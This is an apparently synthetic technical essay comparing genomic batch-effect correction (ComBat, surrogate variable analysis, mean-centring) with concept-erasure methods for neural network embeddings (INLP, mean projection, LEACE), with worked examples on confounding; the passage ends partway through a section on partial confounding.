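# Removing a concept without destroying correlated signal: what genomic batch correction teaches about concept erasure in neural networks

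## Batch effects in genomics and concepts in neural networks

A batch effect is a systematic difference between biological measurements caused by how, when or where a laboratory processed the samples, rather than by their biology. Genomics researchers have spent about two decades developing ways to remove these effects. Concept erasure, a younger technique from machine learning, edits the vectors inside a neural network so that a simple classifier can no longer use them to predict a chosen concept, such as the gender of the person a text describes. In both fields, removing an unwanted signal can also remove a correlated signal that the analyst wants to keep. For instance, if a laboratory ran most of its tumour samples in March and most of its healthy ones in June, removing the difference between months could also remove some of the difference between tumour and healthy tissue. Most of the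 genomic work did not involve neural networks, so the comparison between the fields is an inference from the similarity of their problems.

### Gene expression and the processing date

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, and the amount of that RNA is the gene's expression. Microarrays (chips that bind RNA-derived fragments) and sequencing machines estimate the expression of thousands of genes in each sample. The result is a matrix with a row for each sample and a column for each gene. A sample may be a piece of tumour, a tube of blood or, in single-cell work, one cell. Speed, Gagnon-Bartsch and Jacob (2013), in *Removing Unwanted Variation from High-throughput Omic Data*, say the matrix usually has tens or hundreds of rows, and sometimes thousands.

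Almost anything about how a sample is handled can alter its row. Speed and colleagues list time, place, equipment, operators, reagents and sample quality, among others. Yu, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing and mitigating batch effects in large-scale omics studies*, add the force of the centrifuge, the number of times a sample has thawed, and differences in how people pipette. Instruments report an intensity, which analysts use as a stand-in for the concentration of a molecule. Yu, Mai and colleagues trace the problem to the assumption that the relation between the two is fixed. If a new lot of reagent changes that relation, the readings change even for identical cells. All the genes in a sample pass through the same reagents and scanner, so a single change can shift thousands of columns together, though not all by the same amount.

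A dispute from 2007 shows how large batch effects can be. Spielman and colleagues had reported that about a quarter of the genes they tested differed in expression between people of European and of Asian ancestry. Akey, Biswas and colleagues (2007), in *On the design and analysis of gene expression studies in human populations*, checked the dates stored in the raw data files. The laboratory had processed the European samples mostly in 2003 and 2004, and all the Asian samples in 2005 and 2006. When Akey and colleagues compared the samples by year of processing, they estimated that at least 94% of genes differed. That figure could partly reflect ancestry, so they repeated the comparison among the European samples alone, and 79% of genes still differed between years. In their reply, Spielman and Cheung accepted that processing date and ancestry were confounded, but defended their conclusions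 with other evidence.

The effect is usually smaller than that, but it is common. *Extraction and analysis of signatures from the Gene Expression Omnibus* draws on thousands of studies in a public archive of expression data and uses the date a laboratory scanned each array as a proxy for its batch. On average, batches accounted for about 18.7% of the variance in the data, while the difference between treated and control samples, which the experiments were meant to measure, accounted for about 16.7%.

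At their mildest, batch effects add noise that hides real differences. They do more harm when the batch is correlated with the outcome. Yu and colleagues describe a clinical trial in which a change of RNA-extraction solution shifted a gene-based risk score. The score misclassified 162 patients, 28 of whom received incorrect or unnecessary chemotherapy. In another case, researchers had reported that human and mouse tissues differ more between species than between organs. The human and mouse data came from different study designs, three years apart, and after batch correction the samples tended to group by organ.

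### Embeddings and linear probes

A neural network turns each input, such as a word, a document or an image, into a list of numbers and transforms that list layer by layer. The list at a given layer is the input's embedding. The embeddings of many inputs form a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each dimension. Each column of an expression matrix belongs to a known gene, but the columns of an embedding matrix have no such labels, and a concept typically corresponds to a direction that runs across many of them. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) used a matrix with 26,377 words as rows and 300 columns. In that matrix, subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", and this shared difference estimates a gender direction.

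Researchers look for a concept with a linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced for studying the layers of a network. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the products and a constant. For a two-way label, it predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. With weights 1 and −1 and a constant of 0, the embedding (2, 1) scores 1 and the embedding (−1, 3) scores −4, so they fall into different classes. The researcher fits the weights to labelled examples without changing the network, then tests the probe on held-out examples. The concept is linearly readable if the probe beats the best constant guess. If 60% of the biographies in a collection are about women, always answering "woman" is right 60% of the time, so a probe for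 gender must be more than 60% accurate.

Information that a linear probe misses may still be present in the network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. A network may also carry information that it never uses, so a successful probe doesn't show that the network relies on what the probe found. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still say that drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information requires care.

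### Why researchers erase concepts

Fairness is the oldest motive for concept erasure. In *LEACE*, the paper behind the widely used erasure method of that name, Belrose and colleagues (2023) embedded short biographies with the language model BERT and trained a classifier to predict each person's profession. Within a given profession, the classifier's predictions were correct at different rates for men and women, with a typical gap of 0.198. Erasing gender from the embeddings cut the gap to 0.084 and lowered accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Part of the gain disappeared when they refitted the classifier to the edited embeddings, which raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158.

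In other work the concept is harmless but interferes with the analysis. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, imagine a political scientist who pools senators' tweets with summaries of congressional bills and clusters their embeddings. Many clusters are mostly tweets or mostly bills, whatever the topic. Language has the same effect. In one multilingual search task, the correct counterpart of a document came first only 18% of the time, and erasing the language raised this to 83%. This is the closest thing in text to a batch effect, with a document's source corresponding to the laboratory that processed a sample. As in genomics, better downstream results do not prove that the nuisance is gone. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, compared erasure methods on six text collections and found that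 search and clustering could improve while the source or language remained predictable. In some cases nonlinear probes still succeeded when linear probes did little better than chance.

Erasure also serves as an experiment on the network. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that if a model uses a property for a task, deleting the property should hurt the task. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets the test out in steps:

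1. Check that a probe can find the property.
2. Erase it and measure the loss in performance.
3. Compare that loss with the loss from deleting the same amount of random information.
4. Give the property back explicitly and see whether performance returns.

In BERT, a probe could identify where a phrase begins with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the same answer. When Elazar and colleagues erased this information, the model's word-prediction accuracy stayed at about 94%. Erasing broad parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowered it to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%. Elazar and colleagues note that erasing one property may also remove others that correlate with it, and the fourth step guards against this.

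### Notation and basic terms

Three letters cover both fields.

| Symbol | Meaning | Genomics | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | the data | expression matrix | embedding matrix |
| Z | the unwanted variable | batch | concept to erase |
| Y | the wanted signal | biological group, such as diseased or healthy | task label, such as profession |

Papers differ in their letters. Fan and colleagues, for instance, write Z for the content they want to keep.

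An invented experiment with four samples and one gene is enough to explain the statistical terms.

| Sample | Batch (Z) | Disease (Y) | Reading (X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

The *mean* is the ordinary average. Here it is 4.5 across all four readings, 3 for batch 0 and 6 for batch 1, so batch 1 averages 3 units higher. For embeddings, taking the mean of each column gives an average vector.

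*Covariance* measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. To compute it, we multiply the two quantities' differences from their means in each sample, then average the products. The covariance of the reading and the batch is 0.75. Covariance depends on the units of measurement. *Correlation* removes that dependence by dividing the covariance by the typical spread of each quantity, so it always lies between −1 and 1. The reading and the batch have a correlation of about 0.83.

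A *balanced design* is a data set in which every batch, or every value of a concept, has the same mix of wanted groups. The example is balanced because each batch has one healthy and one diseased sample, so the correlation between Z and Y is zero. Subtracting each batch's mean from its readings gives −1, 1, −1 and 1. This removes the batch difference, and the diseased samples still read 2 units higher than the healthy ones. If the laboratory had put both healthy samples in batch 0 and both diseased ones in batch 1, the same subtraction would also have removed the difference between healthy and diseased samples.

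A *projection* removes a direction from data. Removing the vertical direction takes the point (3, 4) to (3, 0). The direction does not have to be an axis. Suppose a concept lies along the diagonal, where both coordinates are equal. The point (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 2), which lies on the diagonal, and (1, −1), which is perpendicular to it, so removing the diagonal leaves (1, −1).

Belrose and colleagues proved a result that ties these terms to the linear probe. They call a data set linearly guarded when no linear classifier predicts Z from X better than a constant guess, and they showed that this holds exactly when all classes of Z have the same mean vector, or equivalently when X and Z have zero covariance. The link between means and covariance is a short formula:

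Cov(X, Z = j) = P(Z = j) × (mean of X in class j − overall mean of X)

For batch 1 in the example this gives 0.5 × (6 − 4.5) = 0.75, as before. A linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score at the class's mean. If all classes share one mean, their average scores are therefore the same, and under the usual (convex) measures of error the classifier can do no better than a constant prediction. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, because a nonlinear classifier can use differences in spread between classes with the same mean.

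### What counts as unwanted

The matrix alone does not determine whether a variable is Z or Y. In *Toward informed batch correction for single-cell transcriptome integration*, Li, Lücken and colleagues (2026) define a batch effect as variation that differs systematically between batches and is irrelevant to the biological question. They treat some variation as unwanted in any study, such as contamination by stray RNA or differences in sequencing depth between batches. Whether much of the other variation is unwanted depends on the study's purpose. For example, differences in donors' age, sex and genetic background are a nuisance to a researcher cataloguing the cell types that all people share, but they are what a researcher studying human variation wants to measure. Removing them for the first researcher may make the data set useless to the second.

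Gender associations in text also include both bias to remove and meaning to keep. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to remove the association between "receptionist" and "female" but keep the one between "queen" and "female", which is part of the word's meaning. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) makes the same distinction for modern language models. A model should favour "he" over "she" after "The king laughed because", but not after "The salesperson laughed because". A translation system also needs gender information to choose between the German words for a male doctor (*Arzt*) and a female one (*Ärztin*).

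In languages such as Spanish and French, every noun has a grammatical gender, whether or not it refers to a person. Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, therefore estimated two directions in word vectors, one for grammatical gender and one for gender as meaning. Grammatical gender can be the unwanted signal. Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, found that nouns for inanimate things lie closer together when they share a grammatical gender, and that removing this effect during training improved the word vectors. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, also try to suppress grammatical gender in such nouns while preserving the contrast between pairs like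 *actor* and *actriz*. The two kinds of gender are hard to separate because they overlap in use. Xiao and Li give the example of *luna*, the Spanish word for the moon, which is grammatically feminine and often associated by writers with softness and emotion.

### The problem of correlated variables

Fan and colleagues justify their method with a model in which an embedding is the sum of uncorrelated parts for content, source and noise. They note that if content and source depend on each other, the projection may distort the content too. Content and source often do depend on each other in real collections. For example, senators tweet about a different mix of subjects than bills cover.

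Both fields have reported such losses. Li and colleagues report that after researchers merged 14 data sets into an atlas of the human lung, they could no longer distinguish some rare immune cells that the original studies had identified. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) reports that two standard methods for erasing stereotyped gender from Llama language models also greatly reduced the models' reliance on factual gender. In both cases, researchers had an independent record of what should have survived, either cell labels from earlier studies or scores for how strongly a profession's name itself indicates gender. Analysts often have no such record. The practical questions are how much of Z they can remove when it correlates with Y, how much of Y they lose in the process, and how they would detect that loss.

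## How each field removes an unwanted variable

Most corrections in both fields equalize averages, across batches in genomics and across the classes of a concept in neural networks. They differ in how they estimate the gap between the averages and in what else they remove.

### Batch means and the two-way model

Batch mean-centring, the simplest correction in genomics, takes one gene at a time, averages its readings within each batch and subtracts that average from every reading in the batch:

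corrected reading = reading − mean of the gene in that batch

The analyst can then add back the gene's overall mean to keep the readings on their original scale. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015) point out in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* that this does not affect comparisons between groups. In the earlier four-sample example, it changes the corrected readings from −1, 1, −1 and 1 to 3.5, 5.5, 3.5 and 5.5.

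In an unbalanced design, a batch's mean also reflects the mix of groups in it. Suppose batch 0 has three healthy samples that read 2 and one diseased sample that reads 4, while batch 1 has one healthy sample that reads 5 and three diseased samples that read 7. Within either batch, the diseased samples read 2 units higher. Within either group, batch 1 reads 3 units higher. But the batch means are 2.5 and 6.5, a gap of 4 rather than 3, because batch 1 has more diseased samples. Centring removes the whole gap, so across both batches the diseased samples average only 1.5 units higher than the healthy ones.

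A two-way linear model estimates both effects together:

reading = α + β(group) + γ(batch) + noise

Here α is a baseline, β is the effect of the group and γ is the effect of the batch. The analyst estimates all three by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors, and subtracts only the estimated γ. Nygaard and colleagues explain that the model in effect estimates group differences by comparing samples within the same batch. In the example, the estimated effects are 2 for disease and 3 for batch, so the correction leaves the disease difference at 2. When readings are noisy, the estimate of γ has an error, which stays in the corrected data. In a balanced design, the two-way model and centring give the same result.

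Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction*, set the model out in matrix form. For all genes at once, it amounts to:

X = YB + ZC + noise

corrected X = X − ZĈ

In these formulas, Y and Z are tables with a row for each sample. Y has a column for each group and Z has a column for each batch, with a 1 marking the sample's group or batch. B and C hold the group and batch effects on each gene, and Ĉ is the estimate of C. The removeBatchEffect function in limma, a software package for analysing expression data, makes this kind of correction. An analyst can also include Z in the model that tests genes for group differences, without producing a corrected matrix. Li, Zhang and colleagues call this a one-step correction, and they call cleaning the data before testing a two-step correction.

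### ComBat

Batches can differ in spread as well as in average. ComBat, which Johnson, Li and Rabinovic published in 2007, corrects both. Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies*, give a model equivalent to this one, with separate values for each gene:

reading = α + β(group) + γ(batch) + δ(batch) × noise

The new term, δ, stretches or compresses the noise within a batch. The correction has four steps:

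1. Fit the baseline and group effects, subtract them from each reading, and divide by the gene's typical noise σ. This gives a standardised value s = (x − α̂ − β̂) / σ̂, which puts all genes on the same scale.
2. For each gene in each batch, compute the mean γ̂ and the variance δ̂² of the standardised values.
3. Shrink these estimates towards the values that are typical of all genes in that batch, which gives γ\* and δ\*.
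4. Remove the shrunken batch effects and return to the original scale: corrected x = (σ̂ / δ\*) × (s − γ\*) + α̂ + β̂.

The third step matters most for small batches. According to the abstract on Boston University's page *‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data*, earlier methods often needed batches of more than 25 samples, while most microarray studies had far fewer. In a batch of four, one gene's mean is unreliable, but thousands of other genes were handled the same way, so they indicate what shifts are plausible.

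*Removing batch effects from purified plasma cell gene expression microarrays* describes how ComBat uses this information. It treats the shifts of all genes in a batch as draws from a normal distribution, and their variances as draws from an inverse-gamma distribution (a skewed distribution over positive numbers). It estimates both distributions from the data, hence the name "empirical Bayes". The shrunken shift is then a weighted average:

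γ\* = (nτ²γ̂ + δ²m) / (nτ² + δ²)

Here n is the number of samples in the batch, δ² is the variance of the gene's standardised values in that batch, and m and τ² are the mean and variance of the shifts across genes. Suppose m is 1, τ² is 0.25, δ² is 1, and a gene's estimated shift is 2. With four samples, ComBat uses a shift of 1.5, halfway between the gene's estimate and the mean across genes. With 40 samples, it uses about 1.9.

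Zhang and colleagues added two variants of ComBat. One corrects only the means, for cases where batches differ in spread for legitimate reasons, such as patients varying more than cells in a dish. The other holds one batch fixed and adjusts the rest to match it. Ordinary ComBat estimates a common mean from all the samples, so adding a batch changes the corrected values of samples already in the data set. This is a problem for a diagnostic test, because the genes chosen using the earlier values may no longer be the right ones.

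ComBat is also used outside genomics. Brainder (2026) describes it as a popular way to remove differences between scanners and sites from brain images, and provides code that estimates batch effects on training data and applies those estimates to test data.

### Surrogate variable analysis

Centring, the two-way model and ComBat all need a list of batches. Surrogate variable analysis (SVA), which Leek and Storey (2007), in *Capturing Heterogeneity in Gene Expression Studies by Surrogate Variable Analysis*, introduced, looks for unwanted variation whose source nobody recorded. *Weaker selection on genes with treatment-specific expression*, a study of the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, uses a version of the model that splits each reading into four parts:

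reading = gene's mean + effect of Y on the gene + Σ (gene's sensitivity to factor × sample's value of factor) + noise

Each hidden factor has one value per sample, and each gene has its own sensitivity to it. A factor might follow the processing date, the patients' age or a mixture of several causes. Leek and Storey estimate the factors as follows:

1. Remove the estimated effect of Y from every gene. In the residuals, find the patterns across samples that account for the most variation, and keep those that explain more than chance would.
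2. For each pattern, find the genes that follow it.
3. Return to the original readings of those genes and build a surrogate variable from them.
4. Include the surrogate variables as covariates (additional explanatory variables) in the final analysis.

Step 3 uses the original readings because a hidden factor may correlate with Y. The residuals have no linear relation to Y by construction, so a factor estimated from them alone could not show that correlation.

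Leek and Storey simulated 1,000 studies, each with 1,000 genes and 20 samples. In each study, disease affected 300 genes and a hidden factor affected about as many, with some overlap. SVA found exactly one surrogate variable in 99.5% of the studies, and its average correlation with the hidden factor was 0.95, even though SVA flagged only 30.5% of the genes affected by that factor, along with 9.9% of the unaffected ones. However, the simulation drew the hidden factor independently of disease, which is the easier case.

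Li, Zhang and colleagues note that SVA and ComBat have different workflows. SVA leaves the data unchanged and adds factors to the model, while ComBat produces a corrected matrix for a separate analysis. RUV, a related family of methods, estimates the factors using control genes or samples. SVA is still in use. *Gene expression meta-analysis in the prefrontal cortex*, a 2026 study of suicide risk, estimated surrogate variables in its data sets and made them available to its limma models alongside sex, age and other covariates.

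### INLP and mean projection

Researchers who erase a concept from a network usually have labels for a training set and want an edit that also works on unlabelled inputs. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced, learns such an edit from a series of linear probes:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict Z from the embeddings.
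2. Delete the direction of the classifier's weights from every embedding.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited embeddings and repeat, until no classifier does better than a constant guess.

The "nullspace" of a classifier is the set of embeddings for which its weighted sum is zero. Projecting embeddings onto the nullspace makes that classifier useless, but another classifier may still predict Z from a different direction. For a concept with two classes, each round of training and projection removes one dimension.

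Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a set of pretrained word vectors, using words whose vectors lay furthest towards "he" or "she". Before INLP, a linear classifier separated the male-leaning and female-leaning words perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. They expected this, since INLP is designed only for linear guardedness.

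*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) explained why INLP needs so many rounds. INLP commonly uses a support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. That gap depends mostly on the points near the boundary. Removing the classifier's direction prevents perfect separation, but most of the points in the two classes can remain apart.

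Their alternative, mean projection, deletes the line that joins the two class means:

w = mean of X in class 1 − mean of X in class 0

x′ = x − (x·w / w·w) w

The dot product x·w multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. If w is (1, 1), the point (3, 1) has x·w = 4 and w·w = 2, so x′ is (1, −1), as in the earlier projection example. The class means differ only along w, so removing the component along w makes them coincide. Removing a concept with k classes takes k − 1 projections.

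Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the GloVe experiments and found that one mean projection removed gender information about as well as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP. A linear classifier with three classes (male-leaning, female-leaning and neutral) scored about 34% after mean projection and 35% after INLP, both near chance. Mean projection also changed the words' nearest neighbours less. INLP did better on some other measures, such as agreement with human ratings of word similarity, but adding random projections after mean projection produced the same improvement. This suggests that INLP's advantage on those measures came from deleting more directions rather than from finding better ones. Mean projection's main weakness is sensitivity to outliers, since a few extreme points can pull a class mean away from most of its members.

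### LEACE

*LEACE* proves that linear guardedness, equal class means and zero covariance between X and Z are equivalent, which explains why mean projection needs only one step. Equal means are necessary because, if the means differ, a classifier can achieve a lower cross-entropy loss (a standard measure of error for predicted probabilities) than the best constant prediction by giving a small weight to the direction in which they differ.

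Suppose an eraser multiplies each embedding by a matrix P and adds a constant. Write Σxz for the table of covariances between each dimension of X and each class of Z. The edited embeddings then have covariance PΣxz with Z, so the eraser achieves linear guardedness exactly when

PΣxz = 0

Many matrices meet this condition, including one that sets every embedding to zero. LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", is the choice that changes the embeddings least, as measured by the average squared distance between old and new. It has three steps:

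1. *Whiten* the data. Subtract the mean, then rescale and mix the dimensions so that they all have variance 1 and no correlation with one another.
2. *Project*. Delete the directions in which the whitened data covary with Z.
3. *Unwhiten*. Reverse the rescaling and mixing, and add the mean back.

In a single formula, where W is the whitening matrix, W⁺ reverses it, and Q projects onto the directions to delete:

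x′ = x − W⁺QW(x − mean of X)

Whitening helps when dimensions correlate. Suppose N and Z are independent and each equals 1 or −1 with equal probability, and an embedding consists of N and N + Z. Only the second number covaries with Z, so mean projection deletes it and returns (N, 0). LEACE uses the correlation between the two numbers to keep the part of the second that does not involve Z, and returns (N, N). Neither result contains linear information about Z, but the average squared change is 2 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE.

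When a concept has many classes, LEACE removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of classes. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict part of speech more accurately than always guessing the most common class. They also extended LEACE to every layer of a network, which they call concept scrubbing. Editing one layer changes the inputs to the next, so they fit an eraser to the first layer, apply it, and run the edited embeddings forward before fitting the next eraser.

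INLP (2020) and LEACE (2023) remain standard points of comparison. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) tests both alongside five other erasers, including SPLINCE (which also uses the task label), LEOPARD and Obliviator, all from 2025. The paper's own method first trains a transformation to separate the concept from the task, and can then pass the result to any of these erasers. On short biographies, a profession classifier's accuracy for the group it handled worst was 59.5% after LEACE alone and 81.6% when the transformation came first. The method also uses LEACE to measure how much erasing one concept harms the prediction of another. In d_model's *Discovering concept editing algorithms with LLM agents*, AI agents invented erasers that hide concepts from nonlinear probes better than LEACE does, with edits just as small.

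### Oracle LEACE and batch mean-centring

EleutherAI, a research group that helped develop LEACE, has also published an "oracle" version for cases where the label of every input is available. It allows a smaller edit:

x′ = x − Σxz Σzz⁺ (z − mean of Z)

Σzz⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the covariance matrix of Z. The term subtracted from x is the least-squares prediction, from the label z alone, of x's deviation from the overall mean. The result is the residual from regressing X on Z, plus a constant that preserves the overall mean.

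When Z is categorical, the least-squares prediction for each input is the mean of its class, so the formula becomes:

x′ = x − mean of x's class + overall mean

This is algebraically identical to batch mean-centring with the overall mean added back, though EleutherAI does not mention genomics. For two classes coded 0 and 1, the edit is x′ = x + (p − z)d, where p is the share of inputs in class 1 and d is the difference between the class means. In the four-sample example, p is 0.5 and d is 3, so the edit adds 1.5 to each reading in batch 0 and subtracts 1.5 from each reading in batch 1, which again gives 3.5, 5.5, 3.5 and 5.5.

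EleutherAI's proof therefore applies to the older method too. Among all edits that leave no linear trace of the batch, centring changes the data least. The two-way model does leave a linear trace in an unbalanced design, because it regresses X on Y and Z together. In the eight-sample example, the batch means after the two-way correction are 2.5 and 3.5. A linear probe could still predict the batch from the readings, because diseased samples have higher readings and batch 1 has more of them.

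### Shifting a class or deleting a direction

Centring moves every member of a class by the same amount, which preserves the differences between members. A projection removes all variation along a direction from every input, including variation unrelated to Z.

Suppose each input has two numbers:

x1 = 2Z + noise

x2 = Y + noise

Let Z and Y be independent, each equal to 0 or 1 half the time, and let the two noise terms be independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The class means of the input are (0, 0.5) for Z = 0 and (2, 0.5) for Z = 1, so the two classes differ only in x1. An input with Z = 1, Y = 0 and noise of 0.5 and −0.2 then changes as follows:

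| Method | x1 | x2 | Variance of x1 across all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.5 | −0.2 | 2 |
| Centring (overall mean added back) | 1.5 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Mean projection | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| LEACE | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |

All three methods leave x2 unchanged. Centring removes the half of x1's variance that comes from Z and keeps the noise. Mean projection sets x1 to 0 for every input, and LEACE sets it to the overall mean of 1. LEACE can rebuild part of a deleted dimension only from other dimensions that correlate with it, and no other dimension correlates with x1 here.

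The model's noise term may include useful signal. If x1 were a gene measurement, its noise would include real differences between patients, and a projection would erase them along with the batch effect. BERT embeddings have 768 dimensions, so removing one direction usually loses less useful information, though the amount still depends on what else that direction encodes.

### Labels for new samples

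Centring also requires the class label of each sample it corrects. Brainder's version of ComBat similarly requires each new sample's batch label, because it uses the effect estimated for that batch. It can't correct a scanner or site missing from the training data, so a researcher can't use it to test how well a model works at an entirely new hospital. A projection applies the same fixed formula to every input without using its label, which suits a language model in use, where the incoming text is unlabelled.

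An edit that uses the label Z can also write information about Z into the data. Suppose every raw reading is a whole number and two batches have means of 3.2 and 5.7. Before centring, a reading of 4 could have come from either batch. After centring, it becomes 0.8 or −1.7, and the decimal part reveals the batch. A linear probe cannot use this, but a nonlinear one could.

In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI similarly found that neural networks trained from scratch on data edited with oracle LEACE often predicted the erased concept better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI therefore recommends ordinary LEACE when a network will train on the edited embeddings. Ordinary LEACE edits each input without using its label, so it can't add information about the label. Batch-centred expression data has no such guarantee when an analyst feeds it to a flexible classifier, though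 the experiments did not include that case.

### Directions among samples and among features

Centring and surrogate variables act across the samples in a matrix, while concept erasers act across its dimensions. In the four-sample example, the batch labels form the list (0, 0, 1, 1), with one number per sample. A surrogate variable also has one number per sample, but its values need not be 0 or 1. A gender direction in the word vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied is a list of 300 numbers, one for each dimension of the embedding.

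If X has a row for each sample and a column for each feature, and G holds the batch labels or surrogate variables as columns, then (leaving out constants) the two operations are:

removing sample factors: corrected X = (I − G(GᵀG)⁻¹Gᵀ) X

erasing a concept: corrected X = X Pᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves X unchanged, and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The matrix in front of X has one row and one column per sample, so it has no entry for a new sample. The matrix after X has one row and one column per feature, so it applies to any new embedding from the same layer.

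The two operations also remove different kinds of dimensions. In Leek and Storey's simulation, regressing out one surrogate variable would remove one of the 20 dimensions along which samples can vary, but keep all 1,000 genes. If that variable were correlated with disease, every gene would lose part of its disease-related difference. Each round of INLP instead removes a dimension from the embedding, regardless of the number of samples.

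Regressing the embeddings on a factor that varies across samples gives one coefficient per dimension, and together these coefficients form a direction in feature space that an eraser could delete. When the factor is a two-class label, the coefficients are the difference between the class means, which is the direction mean projection removes.

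## When the unwanted variable is correlated with the signal to keep

Confounding here means correlation between the unwanted variable Z and the wanted signal Y in the data from which an analyst estimates a correction. It is a property of the data set and need not exist anywhere else. In the earlier example of tumour samples run in March and healthy ones in June, only the laboratory's schedule links month and disease. When Z and Y have two values each, the size of the correlation separates three cases:

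- *No confounding* (correlation 0). Both batches have the same mix of groups.
- *Partial confounding* (a correlation other than 0, 1 or −1). One group is more common in one of the batches, but at least one batch contains both groups.
- *Complete confounding* (correlation 1 or −1). Each batch contains a single group, so anyone who knows a sample's batch also knows its group.

*Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* (Oytam, Sobhanmanesh and colleagues, 2016) compares two extreme designs for an experiment with four treatments, four replicates of each and four batches. If each batch holds only one treatment, a comparison of treatments 1 and 2 measures (T1 − T2) + (B1 − B2), where T is a treatment's effect and B is a batch's. If each batch holds one replicate of every treatment, the batch effects cancel in a comparison of treatment averages. They still add noise within each treatment, so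 correction is useful even in a balanced design.

The completely confounded design is extreme but not uncommon, according to Oytam and colleagues. B1 − B2 is typically much larger than T1 − T2, which also distorts the choice of genes for further study. Analysts often rank genes by the size of their difference and follow up those at the top. In a confounded experiment, genes that only the batch affects can fill the top of the list instead of genes that responded to the treatment.

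### Why no method can resolve complete confounding

The case against correcting a completely confounded data set is a short argument:

1. Each reading is the sum of a baseline α, a group effect β if Y is 1, a batch effect γ if Z is 1, and noise.
2. Z equals Y in every sample.
3. The readings therefore have only two averages: α where both labels are 0, and α + β + γ where both are 1. The two effects enter the data only as a sum.
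4. Adding any number to β and subtracting it from γ leaves the sum unchanged, and with it the probability of every possible data set.
5. A correction method computes its result from the readings and labels. From the same input it returns the same result, whichever pair of effects produced that input.
6. No method can therefore return the right β for every pair.

Suppose the groups differ by 3 units. The disease may account for 1 unit and the batch for 2, or the disease for all 3, or the disease may lower the reading by 1 while the batch raises it by 4. β is therefore not identifiable. More samples from the same design would make the estimate of the total difference more precise, but would not show how much of it comes from the disease and how much from the batch.

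In the matrix form of the two-way model, the group and batch columns are identical, so least squares has infinitely many equally good solutions. Software can return a single answer only by adding an assumption. Dropping the batch column assigns all 3 units to the disease, while centring assigns all 3 to the batch. A method that shrinks its estimates, as ComBat does, may return something in between, but the split comes from the method's assumptions about plausible effects. Extra batches do not help if each still holds only one group. For example, if batches 1 and 2 hold healthy samples and batches 3 and 4 hold diseased samples, the disease column is the sum of the columns for batches 3 and 4.

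The only ways out are to add a premise or to break the second one.

*Outside knowledge* limits the values the effects can take. If earlier experiments showed that a change of reagent raises this gene's reading by 2 units, the disease must account for the remaining 1. Less precise knowledge gives a range, so a batch effect between 1 and 2.5 implies a disease effect between 0.5 and 2. If the outside knowledge is wrong, the error can't be detected from the confounded data.

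*Controls* are measurements that the disease is known not to affect. If a control gene's values are 2 units higher in batch 1, the batch caused the whole difference. The analyst can then subtract 2 from the batch 1 values of the gene of interest, assuming the batch shifts both genes equally.

*New data* break the second premise. A single diseased sample processed in batch 0 already gives an estimate of β, though a noisy one.

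### Partial confounding in numbers

Partial confounding leaves some samples in which Z and Y disagree, and these make it possible to separate the two effects. Let Y and Z be fair coins, each 0 or 1 half the time, that agree in 80% of samples. Their correlation is then 0.6. Let the reading be

x = Y + 2Z + noise

where the noise averages zero. The true group effect is 1 and the true batch effect is 2.

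| Batch (Z) | Group (Y) | Share of samples | Average reading | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 2 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 3 | 0.2 |

Batch 0 has a mean of 0.2 and batch 1 has a mean of 2.8. The batch effect accounts for 2 of the 2.6 gap. The other 0.6 comes from Y, because 80% of the samples in batch 1 have Y = 1, compared with 20% in batch 0. Centring removes the entire gap, including the 0.6 that comes from Y.

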